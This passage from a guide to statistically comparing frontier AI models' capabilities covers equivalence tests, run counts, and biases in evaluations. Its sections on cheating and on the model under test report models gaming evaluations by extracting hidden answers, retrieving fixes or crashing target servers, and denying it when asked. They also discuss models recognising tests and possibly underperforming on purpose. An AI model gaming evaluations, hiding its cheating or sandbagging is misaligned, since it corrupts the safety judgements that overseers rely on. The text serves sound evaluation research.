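A confidence interval leads to the same decision. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains that the models are comparable if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies inside the margin. In this example, the interval runs from −3.4 to 7.4 points, which is within ±10. The level is 90% because each one-sided test allows a 5% error rate at its own end of the interval. A 95% interval would make the test stricter, with an error rate of 2.5%.

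The margin can also be a ratio. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) reports that in drug testing, two formulations count as equivalent if the 90% interval for the ratio of their averages lies between 0.80 and 1.25. Time horizons would need a margin of this kind. Suppose two models had the same estimated horizon, the standard errors calculated earlier for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and a correlation of 0.9 between their errors. The 90% interval for the ratio would be 0.76 to 1.31, so the models would narrowly fail the drug standard.

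### Testing only for a dangerous increase

To support a non-inferiority claim, that A is no more capable than B, the evaluator needs only step 2. The evaluator compares the upper end of the 90% interval with the margin and ignores the lower end, so a much weaker model passes, as it should. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services*, a review of medical trials, describes the method as a one-sided equivalence test that needs fewer participants for the same power.

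The review also warns about a lack of assay sensitivity, meaning that a study can't detect a real difference. Equivalence tests are especially vulnerable to this because a bad evaluation can make two models look alike. With a budget of 10 million tokens, for example, every model would fail AISI's network attack The Last Ones, and after 25 failures each, any two of them would pass a test for being comparable within 10 points. To guard against this, an evaluator can include a third model known to be weaker or stronger and check that the evaluation separates it from the others.

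A company may also need to show that a model is no more capable than the reference on each of several benchmarks. If the model has to pass every test, the error rate stays at 5% without a correction, because a model that exceeds the margin on one benchmark still has to pass that benchmark's own test. But the power falls. With five independent benchmarks and 80% power on each, a model exactly as capable as the reference would pass all five only 33% of the time. Restoring 80% power overall takes about 1.8 times as many runs on each benchmark.

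### Two successes against three

GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten runs of The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten. These results don't establish a difference, because the 95% interval for Mythos Preview's lead is −26 to +44 percentage points. They also don't establish comparability unless the margin for calling the models comparable is at least 39 points, because the 90% interval, calculated by the same method, is −21 to +39 points.

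The narrower claim that GPT-5.5 was no more capable than Mythos would need a margin of more than 21 points. AISI's later figure of three in ten for GPT-5.5 makes the two models' observed rates identical, but the 90% interval for the difference still extends 31 points either side of zero.

No result from ten runs of each model could have established comparability within 20 points. The interval is narrowest when both models fail every run or both succeed on every run, and even then it extends 21 points either side of zero.

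A Bayesian evaluator calculates the posterior probability that the difference lies inside the margin. With a uniform prior for each model and a 10-point margin, the ten runs of each give these probabilities:

| True difference | Probability |
|---|---|
| Mythos ahead by 10 points or more | 46% |
| Less than 10 points either way | 39% |
| GPT-5.5 ahead by 10 points or more | 15% |

The evidence falls far short for an evaluator who wants 95% certainty before calling the models comparable. The one-sided claim that GPT-5.5 isn't ahead by 10 points or more has a probability of 85%, which is also too low. These probabilities depend partly on the priors. Before any runs, two uniform priors give a 19% probability that the models are within 10 points of each other. A prior based on the assumption that models released in the same month are similar would give a higher probability both before and after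 the runs.

Another Bayesian measure, the Bayes factor, compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. With uniform priors again, two successes against three are about twice as probable if the models have the same success probability as if each has its own. That ratio is below 3, which Pawel and colleagues cite as the conventional level for "substantial" evidence. This type of Bayes factor also tests whether the success probabilities are exactly equal, which is almost never true of two AI models. The useful claim is that the difference is too small to matter. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025), a guide for biologists, distinguishes methods that test for the absence of any effect, such as Bayes factors, from methods that test for the absence of a meaningful one. *baymedr*, a statistics package for medical trials, calculates Bayes factors for the second kind of claim, with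 a margin that the user sets.

### How many runs comparability takes

Lakens gives an approximate sample size for an equivalence test when the true difference is zero. For two pass rates that both equal p, it becomes:

n = 8.56 × 2p(1 − p)/δ²

Here n is the number of runs per model needed for 80% power at the 5% level. With a pass rate of 30% and a margin of 10 points, n is about 360. At the earlier estimate of $400 a run, that would cost $144,000 for Mythos. A non-inferiority test replaces 8.56 with 6.18 because it tests only one side of the margin, which reduces n to about 260.

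The table also includes a paired design, in which each model attempts each task once. The paired column assumes that the two models, each with a 30% pass rate, get different results on only 20% of tasks. They would differ on 42% if their results were unrelated.

| Margin | Comparable, separate runs | Comparable, paired tasks | No more capable, separate runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,440 | 690 | 1,040 |
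| 10 points | 360 | 170 | 260 |
| 15 points | 160 | 76 | 115 |
| 20 points | 90 | 43 | 65 |
| 30 points | 40 | 19 | 29 |

Doubling the margin cuts the number of runs needed to a quarter, which makes a wide margin tempting. The smallest run counts are rough estimates, and an evaluator planning so few runs should use exact binomial probabilities. *Sample Size Calculation in Dose Optimization Trials* recommends checking both the exact probability of accepting a treatment that is truly equivalent and the exact probability of not accepting one that is meaningfully worse.

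The required sample size also depends on the pass rate. *artbin*, a program for planning medical trials, gives an example with 90% survival in both groups and a 5-point margin, which requires 457 patients per group. The same calculation applies to two models that both fail 90% of their runs, if the evaluator wants to show that the new model's pass rate is less than 5 points higher than the old one's.

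These figures assume that the models are equally capable. If A is really 5 points ahead and the margin is 10, a non-inferiority test takes about 1,080 runs per model instead of 260, because it has to distinguish a 5-point lead from a 10-point one. If A is really 10 points behind, about 57 runs per model are enough.

Showing that two models are comparable does not take many more runs than showing that they differ. Detecting the difference between 30% and 40% takes about 350 runs per model, almost as many as showing comparability within 10 points. *Superiority and non-inferiority* argues that a medical trial should use the smallest difference that matters to patients as both the difference it is designed to detect and the margin it is designed to exclude. An evaluator who follows this advice can plan one study with a good chance of showing either that the models differ or that they are comparable.

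Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, measured how much pairing reduces the number of questions needed to compare a model with a compressed version that stores its numbers less precisely. Across 1,707 comparisons, the two versions typically disagreed on 12% of questions. Showing equivalence within 2 points would take 1,855 questions if both models answered the same ones, compared with 7,722 for independent samples. Singh's formula uses the one-sided multiplier, so a full equivalence test with 80% power would take about 39% more questions in both cases, but pairing would still reduce the number by roughly three quarters.

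Pairing works well for two versions of one model, but results from different companies' models will probably differ on more tasks. Some of these differences are due to chance in individual runs, and repeating the runs reduces them. With the variances in the earlier planning example (0.10 between tasks, 0.12 between runs, and a correlation of 0.8 between the models' success probabilities), showing that two models are comparable within 10 points takes about 240 tasks with one run each or 55 tasks with ten runs each.

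Two models with equal averages can also differ on particular tasks. In 145 of Singh's comparisons, the compressed model and its original had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. A new model with the same average as an old one might likewise complete an attack that the old one never could, so evaluators who have shown that two models are comparable should still look at the individual tasks.

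### Four possible outcomes

A difference can be statistically significant and still too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026) tested language models on puzzles in English and Korean, and counted a model's scores in the two languages as equivalent if they differed by less than 10 points. On 900 matched pairs of puzzles, four models scored significantly differently in the two languages, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points. The equivalence test was also significant, indicating that the differences were within the 10-point margin.

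Lakens combines the test for a difference with the test for equivalence, which gives four outcomes. All the examples in the table use a margin of 10 points.

| Outcome | 95% interval includes zero? | 90% interval inside the margin? | What the evaluator can conclude | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | No | No | One model is more capable, possibly by enough to matter | 6 of 10 and 0 of 10 |
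| Comparable | Yes | Yes | Any difference is too small to matter | 128 of 400 and 120 of 400 |
| Different but within the margin | No | Yes | One model is more capable, but not by enough to matter | Four models in *NOLLI* |
| Undetermined | Yes | No | The data support neither claim | 3 of 10 and 2 of 10 |

The "different" row covers both strong and weak findings. When one model has six successes and the other has none, the 90% interval for the lead is entirely above the 10-point margin. An interval from 2 to 18 points would fall in the same row, although the true lead could be smaller than the margin.

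### A laboratory trial that found no significant difference

The same reasoning applies to comparisons between people with and without AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked on tasks that together model producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group of 77 could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the developers' safety classifiers. The other 76 participants had only the internet.

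The main outcome, fixed in advance, was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have cut the completion rate by three quarters or made it more than two and a half times as high.

Hong and colleagues planned their trial assuming completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The rate they observed without AI was much lower, which left the trial with only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of completion. "No significant difference" was therefore a likely result even if AI helped substantially.

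Other results from the trial suggest that AI did help somewhat. In growing cells, one of the three core tasks, 68.8% of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059). People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task. After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five of the trial's tasks in a hierarchical Bayesian model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the true ratio is above one.

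This null result does not exclude uplift, the help a model gives to someone attempting a dangerous task. Hong and colleagues conclude that the models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures, but that conclusion is reasonable only if an increase of two and a half times wouldn't be substantial. The upper limit of 2.62 also applies only to models from mid-2025, used by novices after four hours of training.

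The trial also shows that how evaluators express a margin can affect the conclusion. The 90% interval for the effect of AI on completion is about −8 to +5 percentage points, so the two groups would count as comparable under a 10-point margin. But the starting rate is 6.6%, so an increase of five points would mean nearly twice as many people completing the work. For a rare and dangerous outcome, a margin stated as a ratio is often more relevant.

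### Acting on an undetermined result

Most comparisons based on ten runs will be undetermined, but a company still has to choose safeguards and decide whether to release the model. It could treat the new model as more capable until the data show otherwise. Altman and Bland support similar caution in public health, where they question whether a lack of evidence justifies doing nothing. The rule also gives the company a reason to pay for a larger study, because a small one can't justify relaxing safeguards.

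Under this rule, almost every new model would fail. With ten runs of each model, a 10-point margin and a true success rate of 30%, a model identical to the reference would pass a non-inferiority test only about 12% of the time. The rule would impose stricter safeguards almost regardless of the evidence, and people who use the model for defence or medicine would lose out. Its supporters can reply that the developer can pay for more runs. For one network attack, 260 runs of a model like Mythos would cost about $104,000, which is affordable for a company releasing a frontier model.

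That reply is weaker if the claim is about networks in general. With the variances used earlier, the company would need about 40 networks and ten runs of each model on every one. At the earlier figures of $40,000 to build each network and $400 per run, this would cost about $1.9 million. The presumption is still workable at that price for a few of the most serious risks, but not for every capability a company tests.

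An evaluator can avoid a fixed presumption by choosing the option with the lower expected harm. To do this, the evaluator estimates the probability that the new model exceeds the reference by the margin or more, and weighs the harm of wrongly relaxing safeguards against the harm of keeping them needlessly. With the uniform priors, the probability that GPT-5.5 was ahead of Mythos by at least 10 points was 15%. Stricter safeguards would then be worth having if wrongly relaxing them did more than about 5.7 times as much harm as keeping them needlessly (85% divided by 15%).

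Nobody can estimate the harm from a rare catastrophe with much confidence, and with so few runs the probability that relaxing safeguards would be wrong depends heavily on the prior. A company that wants to release its model could choose favourable values for both. But precise values aren't necessary if a wide range of them gives the same answer. If a wrong relaxation would be at least 100 times as harmful as a needless restriction, the safeguards are justified whenever the probability is above 1%, and no reasonable prior would bring it that low after two successes against three. Fixed rules also imply a ratio of harms. Requiring 95% certainty before relaxing safeguards makes sense only if a wrong relaxation is about 19 times as harmful as a needless restriction. A company can limit its freedom to adjust the answer by recording its priors and ranges of harm before the runs.

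The third option is to rely on expert judgement across many tests. AISI based its view that GPT-5.5 had reached a similar level to Mythos on more than the comparison of two successes with three. The Decoder reports that AISI also used 95 capture-the-flag tasks at four levels of difficulty, and that in a simulated attack on an industrial control system, both models got stuck in the ordinary computer network that came before the controls. Specialists can use information that a single test's confidence interval leaves out, such as a shared point of failure or how closely a test resembles a real attack.

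Experts can also be badly wrong. Before the laboratory trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of people without AI and 27% of those with it would complete the core tasks. Hong and colleagues observed 6.6% and 5.2%. Reading many inconclusive tests one by one can also hide a real effect. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks, of which only five found a significant benefit. Together, the trials showed a 22% reduction in deaths, but doctors were slow to recognise it because most of the individual results looked negative. Evaluators could miss a real increase in capability across a set of cyber tests in the same way.

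Both problems have partial remedies. The forecasters overestimated the danger, which is usually the less harmful mistake in a safety decision, although one trial can't show that experts generally err in that direction. An evaluator can also combine the tests in a hierarchical model instead of counting how many were significant. Experts would still decide which tests belong in the model and how far the results apply to real attacks, but their judgement would lead to an estimate with an interval that others can check.

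Which approach takes priority should depend on how easily the company could reverse its decision. If it publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, it can't take them back, so it is safer to presume that the new model is more capable. If it gives a small group of customers access that it can withdraw within a day, an expected-cost calculation informed by experts is reasonable, and the company can continue the evaluation runs while those customers use the model.

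## Errors that a confidence interval leaves out

Two models can pass a well-powered test for comparability because the evaluator gave the stronger one too little memory. Suppose model A succeeds in 53% of runs and model B in 45% under the same conditions, and the margin for a non-inferiority claim is 5 percentage points. B's score comes from an earlier test on hardware with ample memory, but the evaluator tests A under strict memory limits that lower its score by 6 points. A's measured lead therefore averages 2 points instead of 8.

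| Runs per model | Typical 90% interval for A's lead | Chance of wrongly accepting A as no more capable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −10 to 14 points | 11% |
| 400 | −4 to 8 points | 21% |
| 1,000 | −2 to 6 points | 38% |
| 4,000 | 0.2 to 3.8 points | 85% |

In a small study, the interval is usually too wide to fit under the margin, so the evaluator rarely accepts A. More runs narrow the interval and remove this protection, but they don't reduce the 6-point error. An error that lowers both models' scores equally cancels out of the difference, so the errors to look for affect one model more than the other.

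### Token budgets

A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first and limits the newest models most. AISI found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on two sets of software tasks by about 25%. On its cyber tasks, one recent model's 80% time horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million, while the current frontier horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The frontier horizon was therefore about 3 times as long as that model's with the smaller budget and about 3.5 times with the larger one.

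The effect varies by benchmark. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the research paper behind AISI's post, compared the token budgets typical of published tests with larger ones. For the two sets of software tasks, the largest published budgets were about 7 million and 16 million tokens, and exceeding them added only 1.3 and 0.3 points. On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, which test advanced mathematics and expert knowledge, larger budgets added about 12 points on average. These gains varied widely between models (±11 and ±10 points), so the same budget can put one model at a disadvantage in a comparison.

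The main warning sign is a score that is still rising when the runs reach the token limit. To measure this, the same paper compares the score at the limit with the score at half the limit. Suppose a model scores 58.5% at 25 million tokens and 60% at 50 million. Doubling the budget is 0.30 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so the score is rising by 1.5/0.30, or 5 points per tenfold increase. The paper treats any rate below 1 point as a plateau. On AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still above that rate at 50 million tokens, so their scores understate what they could do with a larger budget.

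Evaluators should therefore compare models at several matched budgets. AISI and the security company Irregular looked for the budget with the lowest cost per success, since a small budget produces few successes and a very large one prolongs runs that are going to fail. Choosing that budget is a sensible way to save money, but an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do should use a larger one.

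Scores also depend on whether the model is told if its answers are correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing repeated answers raised performance by 25 points with this feedback and by 9 points without it. Like retries, such feedback is realistic only if the attacker can tell whether an attempt worked.

### Scaffolds, providers and hardware

Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold alone moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. A difference between two companies' published scores may therefore be due to their scaffolds. The simplest check is to run both models in both scaffolds. If one model leads by 6 points in the first scaffold and trails by 3 in the second, the evaluator can't attribute the lead to the model alone.

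Testing every model with the same scaffold makes the comparison cleaner, but Epoch AI notes that measuring frontier capability requires leading products such as Claude Code. For a claim about danger, results with the strongest scaffold are usually more relevant, because an attacker can choose whichever scaffold works best. The evaluator should then choose each model's scaffold using tasks that are not in the final test.

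The provider, the company whose servers run the model, can matter even more. When Epoch AI sent the same science questions to the same open models through different providers, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% through some and below 40% through others, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Some providers had refused requests because of rate limits, cut answers short or imposed lower token limits than they advertised. For this test, but not for its usual evaluations, Epoch AI counted requests that kept failing as wrong answers.

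These faults affected newer models more than established ones. An evaluator who tests a model in its first week could therefore find it no more capable than its predecessor because the provider had not yet fixed the software. To check for this, evaluators can reproduce one of the developer's published scores before they start, and then count technical errors separately from failed attempts.

The computing resources available during a test can also affect a model's score. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six levels of resources, from strict enforcement of each task's recommended limits to no limits. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher without limits than with strict enforcement. Increasing resources to about three times the recommended level reduced crashes from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks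 but hardly changed the success rate, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway.

Beyond that level, crashes fell by another 1.6 points but successes rose by almost 4, so the additional memory was helping the model solve tasks. In one task, some models first install a large set of data-science tools, which exhausts a small memory allowance before they write any code. Others do the mathematics with the standard library and need far less memory. Strict limits would favour models that use the standard library, while generous limits would favour those that install the tools, even if all the models had the same hardware.

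Anthropic advises evaluators to set a guaranteed resource allowance and a higher cut-off, close enough together that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance would explain. It also suggests distrusting leads of less than 3 points on agentic leaderboards until the test conditions are known to match. On SWE-bench, a fivefold increase in memory raised scores by only 1.5 points, so how large a lead to distrust depends on the benchmark.

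### Cheating and faulty tasks

A model can also succeed by cheating, without having the skill the task is meant to measure. AISI found that every model it tested for cheating in cyber evaluations tried to cheat, and that models did not reliably admit it when asked. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, from 475 runs each. If every such run counted as a success, cheating would add 5 points more to GPT-5.4's score than to Opus 4.7's.

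METR (2026) tried to estimate a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs in which it detected cheating.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
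|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the first estimate puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The third estimate would put it far ahead of both.

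Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. It also means assuming that the remaining runs represent the missing ones. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

Counting cheating as failure can badly understate a model's capability, because a model that looked up an answer might have solved the task without doing so. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks. Counting those runs as failures would have cut its score from 87.1% to about 32%. When Cursor restricted internet access and hid the later history of the code, Opus 4.8 still scored 73.0%. Cursor's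 own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, so the gap between the two models grew from 12 points to 19. Rerunning the tasks with the loophole closed is therefore better than rescoring the old runs.

Finding the loopholes requires reading transcripts, the records of what a model did in each run. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), searched old transcripts with an AI tool and found that successful cheating accounted for at least 0.1% to 4.8% of runs, depending on the benchmark and the type of cheating. The highest figure came from a cyber test in which models crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended weakness.

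CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends using several AI reviewers, giving them the intended solution, and having people check what they flag. CAISI also rewrote its instructions to tell models which actions counted as cheating. While reading other evaluators' transcripts, it discovered that they had run SWE-bench Verified without internet access, whereas CAISI had allowed it. That difference could not have been detected from the scores' confidence intervals.

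Faulty tasks can make a score too low or too high. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. Some tests reject correct solutions, some instructions omit a requirement or mislead the model, and some tests accept partial fixes. If 30% of the tasks were impossible, a 10-point lead on the sound tasks would shrink to 7 points overall. But the best models passed 80.3% of all tasks, so even with a perfect score on the sound tasks, they must have passed about a third of the broken ones.

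OpenAI used an automated filter to flag 286 of the 731 tasks, then had AI agents and five software engineers per task examine the flagged tasks in separate reviews. The agents' review, which ended with a human judgement, found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers found 249. An evaluator with a smaller budget can start with the tasks on which the two models differ, since these determine the difference between their scores. A random sample of the other tasks is also worth checking, because some may have faults that made both models fail.

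### Model graders

Many evaluations use a language model to grade written answers. The grader may give higher scores to long or confident answers, which favours models that write that way. Evaluators usually guard against this by comparing some of its grades with human grades and reporting how well they agree. Arawjo argues that even high agreement doesn't justify treating the grader's scores as correct.

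In simulations with rating scales, false findings were most common when agreement was between about 0.80 and 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement). This can happen because a precise grader adds little random noise, so even a small bias towards one group of answers becomes statistically significant. With pass/fail grades, higher agreement reduced false findings but didn't eliminate them.

Arawjo's main example uses 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. A panel of six AI graders agreed reasonably well with human raters (0.66), and its raw scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.00019). Human grades for all the essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The AI graders had scored essays on one topic too high and those on another too low.

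Arawjo's software, evalstats, corrects for such bias with a method called prediction-powered inference. The AI grader scores many answers, and people also grade a small random sample of them. The evaluator uses the average difference between the human and AI grades to estimate the grader's bias, then removes that bias from the larger set. In the essay example, correcting with 30 human-graded essays per topic raised the p-value from 0.00019 to 0.31.

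The same method works for comparing two AI models. Suppose a grader passes 70% of 1,000 answers from model A and 60% of 1,000 from model B. Experts and the grader both mark another 100 random answers from each model.

1. On A's 100 answers, the experts' pass rate is 8 points lower than the grader's. On B's it is 1 point lower.
2. The corrected pass rates are 62% and 59%, so A's lead falls from 10 points to 3.
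3. The grader's scores give the original lead a standard error of 2.1 points. If the experts and the grader disagree on 12 of A's answers and 5 of B's, the correction has a standard error of 4.0 points.
4. Combining the two gives 4.6 points, and a 95% interval of about −6 to 12.

The uncorrected interval would have been 6 to 14 points, which is too narrow because it leaves out the grader's errors. The experts' 200 grades alone would give an interval about 27 points wide, compared with 18 for the corrected one, so the grader is still useful.

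Humans must grade a random sample of answers, separate from any used to tune the grader. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human grades per model. With a moderately accurate grader, whose scores have a squared correlation of 0.4 with human scores, the method gives about the same precision as 1.5 times as many human grades. Below 0.2, the grader adds too little to be worth using. The correction also assumes that the human grades are right, which may be doubtful for weapons questions that even specialists find hard to judge.

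### The model under test

Two results under one model name may come from different checkpoints, as with the two versions of Mythos Preview that AISI tested. A version with safeguards can also score lower because it refuses to attempt a task. OpenAI gave METR both the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version. The evaluator should record the exact version tested and avoid comparing a model with safeguards to one without them, since the difference in scores would also reflect the safeguards.

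Refusals often show up in the transcripts. AISI systematically reviewed 6,390 transcripts from its own tests and found refusals and faults in tool use. A run that ends for either reason is poor evidence that a model lacks the skill. If one model refuses much more often than the other, the evaluator should ask for a version of it without safeguards before comparing capability.

Evaluators may also put more effort into one model than another. If an evaluator spent three weeks improving the prompts and tools for a new model, then compared it with an older model's score that took an afternoon to produce, the new model would look too strong. A company creates the same problem when it tunes its tools for its own model and runs a competitor's with default settings. AISI's *Science of Evaluations* series includes a structured protocol for experiments on elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's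 full ability. A simple check is to give both models the same number of hours and prompt variants, then see whether either is still improving when the time runs out.

The hardest error to detect occurs when a model recognises a test and behaves differently in it, for instance by underperforming on purpose. METR observed substantial awareness of the evaluation environment in GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour, but this alone doesn't show that the model underperformed on purpose.

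Evaluators can check for deliberate underperformance by comparing results on obviously artificial tasks with results on realistic ones, looking for unexplained failures on easy tasks, and reading the model's written reasoning where they have access to it. None of these checks is conclusive. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, so a transcript with no sign of deliberate failure is only weak evidence against it. This uncertainty matters most for claims that a model is below a threshold or no more capable than another, because underperformance makes those claims easier to support.

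### Sensitivity analysis and bounds

A sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation under different assumptions to see whether the conclusion changes. In the example with memory limits, 4,000 runs gave an interval of 0.2 to 3.8 points for A's lead, and the margin was 5. If A's score were 1.2 points too low, correcting it would bring the upper end to the margin. Since Anthropic found that memory and other resources could change a score by up to 6 points, the evaluator shouldn't conclude that A is no more capable without matching the hardware.

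Bounds show the whole range that the assumptions allow. If the limits could have lowered A's score by anything from 0 to 6 points, its lead could be anywhere from 0.2 to 9.8 points, a range that includes the true lead of 8. Even unlimited runs would only narrow the range to between 2 and 8 points. The evaluator can narrow it further by rerunning A with ample hardware, even on a subset of the tasks, to measure the effect of the limits directly.

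An evaluator with evidence about the likely size of the error can put a prior on it. Treating every value from 0 to 6 points as equally plausible would centre the estimate of A's lead at 5 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 9. This interval is narrower than the bounds only because of the prior. If several errors could all push the result in the same direction, the evaluator should add their limits in full. For example, errors of up to 3 and 4 points could together shift the result by 7.

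The same approach works for disputed runs. Suppose A succeeds honestly in 50% of its runs and cheats in another 14%, while B succeeds honestly in 45% and cheats in 9%. Without cheating, A could have succeeded in 50% to 64% of its runs and B in 45% to 54%, so A's lead could be anywhere from −4 to 19 points before allowing for chance. Counting all the cheating as failure gives a lead of 5 points and counting it all as success gives 10, but neither rule shows how often each model would have succeeded honestly. If the decision is the same across the whole range, the evaluator can leave the dispute unresolved. Otherwise, the evaluator can start by repeating the runs in which a model cheated.

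### Uncertainty without an interval

Recht (2026) argues in *Unimaginative Uncertainty* that most uncertainty can't be quantified. He was responding to the economist Charles Manski, who had criticised government officials for publishing forecasts without any measure of uncertainty. Recht says that error bars depend on a chain of modelling decisions that nobody can verify, and that it is often unclear how an interval should change a policy. He thinks people would rather know what to do if the forecast is wrong.

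Recht's criticism applies to much of this section's evidence. The interval of 5 to 40 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol depends on a scoring rule, and no calculation can prove that the rule is right. Recht says a good engineer would double the error bars. On a logarithmic scale, that would raise Sol's upper limit to about 140 hours, well below the 270 hours that METR got by counting the cheating runs as successes.

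Discussing the limits of evalstats, Arawjo argues that statisticians can dispute the choice of method, but that reporting no uncertainty, or testing raw AI grades as if they were correct, is far riskier. An interval is also useful even when it leaves out most of the uncertainty. If chance alone could explain the difference between two models, an evaluator can reject a claim that one is stronger without knowing anything about scaffolds or cheating.

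Recht is right that this isn't enough for a decision. Bounds help only partly, because someone has to estimate how large each error could be, and nobody can currently do that with confidence for a model that may be hiding its ability. Before releasing such a model, a company can still decide which signs of greater capability it will watch for and who will look for them, and work out how quickly it could withdraw access.

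## Reporting a result and its uncertainty

An outside reader can check a comparison only with the numbers the evaluator publishes. The reader can calculate a confidence interval from "three successes in ten runs" but not from "30%" alone, which could also mean 300 successes in a thousand runs.

### What to include

A report that compares two models should contain:

- the claim, the reference model, the margin and the planned analysis, with the date on which the evaluator fixed them
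- the number of tasks, how the evaluator chose them, and the number of runs per task for each model
- the number of successes for each model, preferably task by task
- every run that the evaluator excluded, repeated or rescored, and the reason
- an interval for each score, with its level, its method and the variation it covers (runs, tasks or both)
- the difference between the scores, with its own interval
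- the test conditions for each model, including the exact version, safeguards, scaffold, token budget, hardware and grader
- any analysis that the evaluator added after seeing the results

Excluding runs can change a result more than the choice of confidence interval does. Suppose two models each succeed in nine of 20 runs, but the evaluator drops six of model A's failed runs because they hit a time limit. A's pass rate rises from 45% to 64%, and it appears to lead by 19 points. Dropping the runs would be reasonable if a server had stalled, but wrong if the model was slow. A reader who sees only "64% of valid runs" can't tell why the runs were dropped, or how many there were.

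Anyone can calculate the paired interval for the difference between two models' scores from task-by-task counts. An evaluator who can't publish those counts can instead give the correlation between the models' scores across tasks. Anthropic recommends reporting this correlation, and found values between 0.3 and 0.7 for frontier models on popular evaluations. Differences within that range can change a conclusion. If each score has a standard error of 4 points and one model leads by 9, a correlation of 0.3 gives a 95% interval for the lead of about −0.3 to 18 points, which includes zero. A correlation of 0.7 narrows the interval to about 3 to 15 points, which excludes it.

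A news report can omit most of the list and still be useful if it gives the sample size. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. (CAISSI is the new name of CAISI.) The best of roughly 30 models answered about 67% correctly. If each model answered every question once and the questions are unrelated, the 95% interval for that score is 63% to 71%. The article's figures aren't enough to tell whether any of the top models is better than the others.

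### Faults in charts and wording

The table lists some common faults and gives a better sentence for each. The numbers come from examples in earlier sections, except those in the first two captions, which are invented.

| Fault | Better sentence |
|---|---|
| Bars of one standard error, with no label | "Bars show 95% Wilson intervals from 40 runs per model and cover variation between runs of this task only." |
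| A band from the worst of ten runs to the best | "Each dot is one run, the line is the average of ten, and the band is the 95% confidence interval for that average." |
| Bold type for the top score | "GPT-5.5 had the highest observed score, 71.4%, but its lead over Mythos Preview is small enough to be due to chance." |
| "The models are comparable" | "The 90% interval for the difference is −3.4 to 7.4 points, inside the 10-point margin that we set before testing." |
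| "The gap is within the margin of error" | "Mythos Preview finished three runs in ten and GPT-5.5 two. The 95% interval for the difference is −26 to +44 points, so either model could be much better." |

Bars of one standard error mislead because many readers take them for the full range of plausible values, when they capture the true value only about 68% of the time. Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* shows a chart in which GPT-5.5 looks like the clear winner because its bar doesn't overlap the others. When Arawjo widens the bars to 95% intervals, they overlap. Even if two models were equally capable and had the same standard error, their one-standard-error bars would not overlap in about 16% of studies.

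Arawjo suggests roughly doubling standard-error bars when reading a chart, but warns that this works poorly for samples under about 30. Standard errors still belong in the report because readers need them to calculate other intervals. Anthropic's advice to report standard errors is therefore compatible with Arawjo's advice not to draw them as error bars.

A report that gives a credible interval should also state the prior. Across the three priors compared earlier, the upper limit after ten straight failures ranges from 10% to 30%. The choice of prior can therefore matter, even though Arawjo calls the distinction between confidence and credible intervals largely irrelevant to practical decisions.

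A band from the worst run to the best usually widens as runs are added. The table compares its width with that of a confidence interval. Both widths are in standard deviations of a single run and assume normally distributed scores.

| Runs | Average width, worst run to best | Width of the 95% interval for the average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
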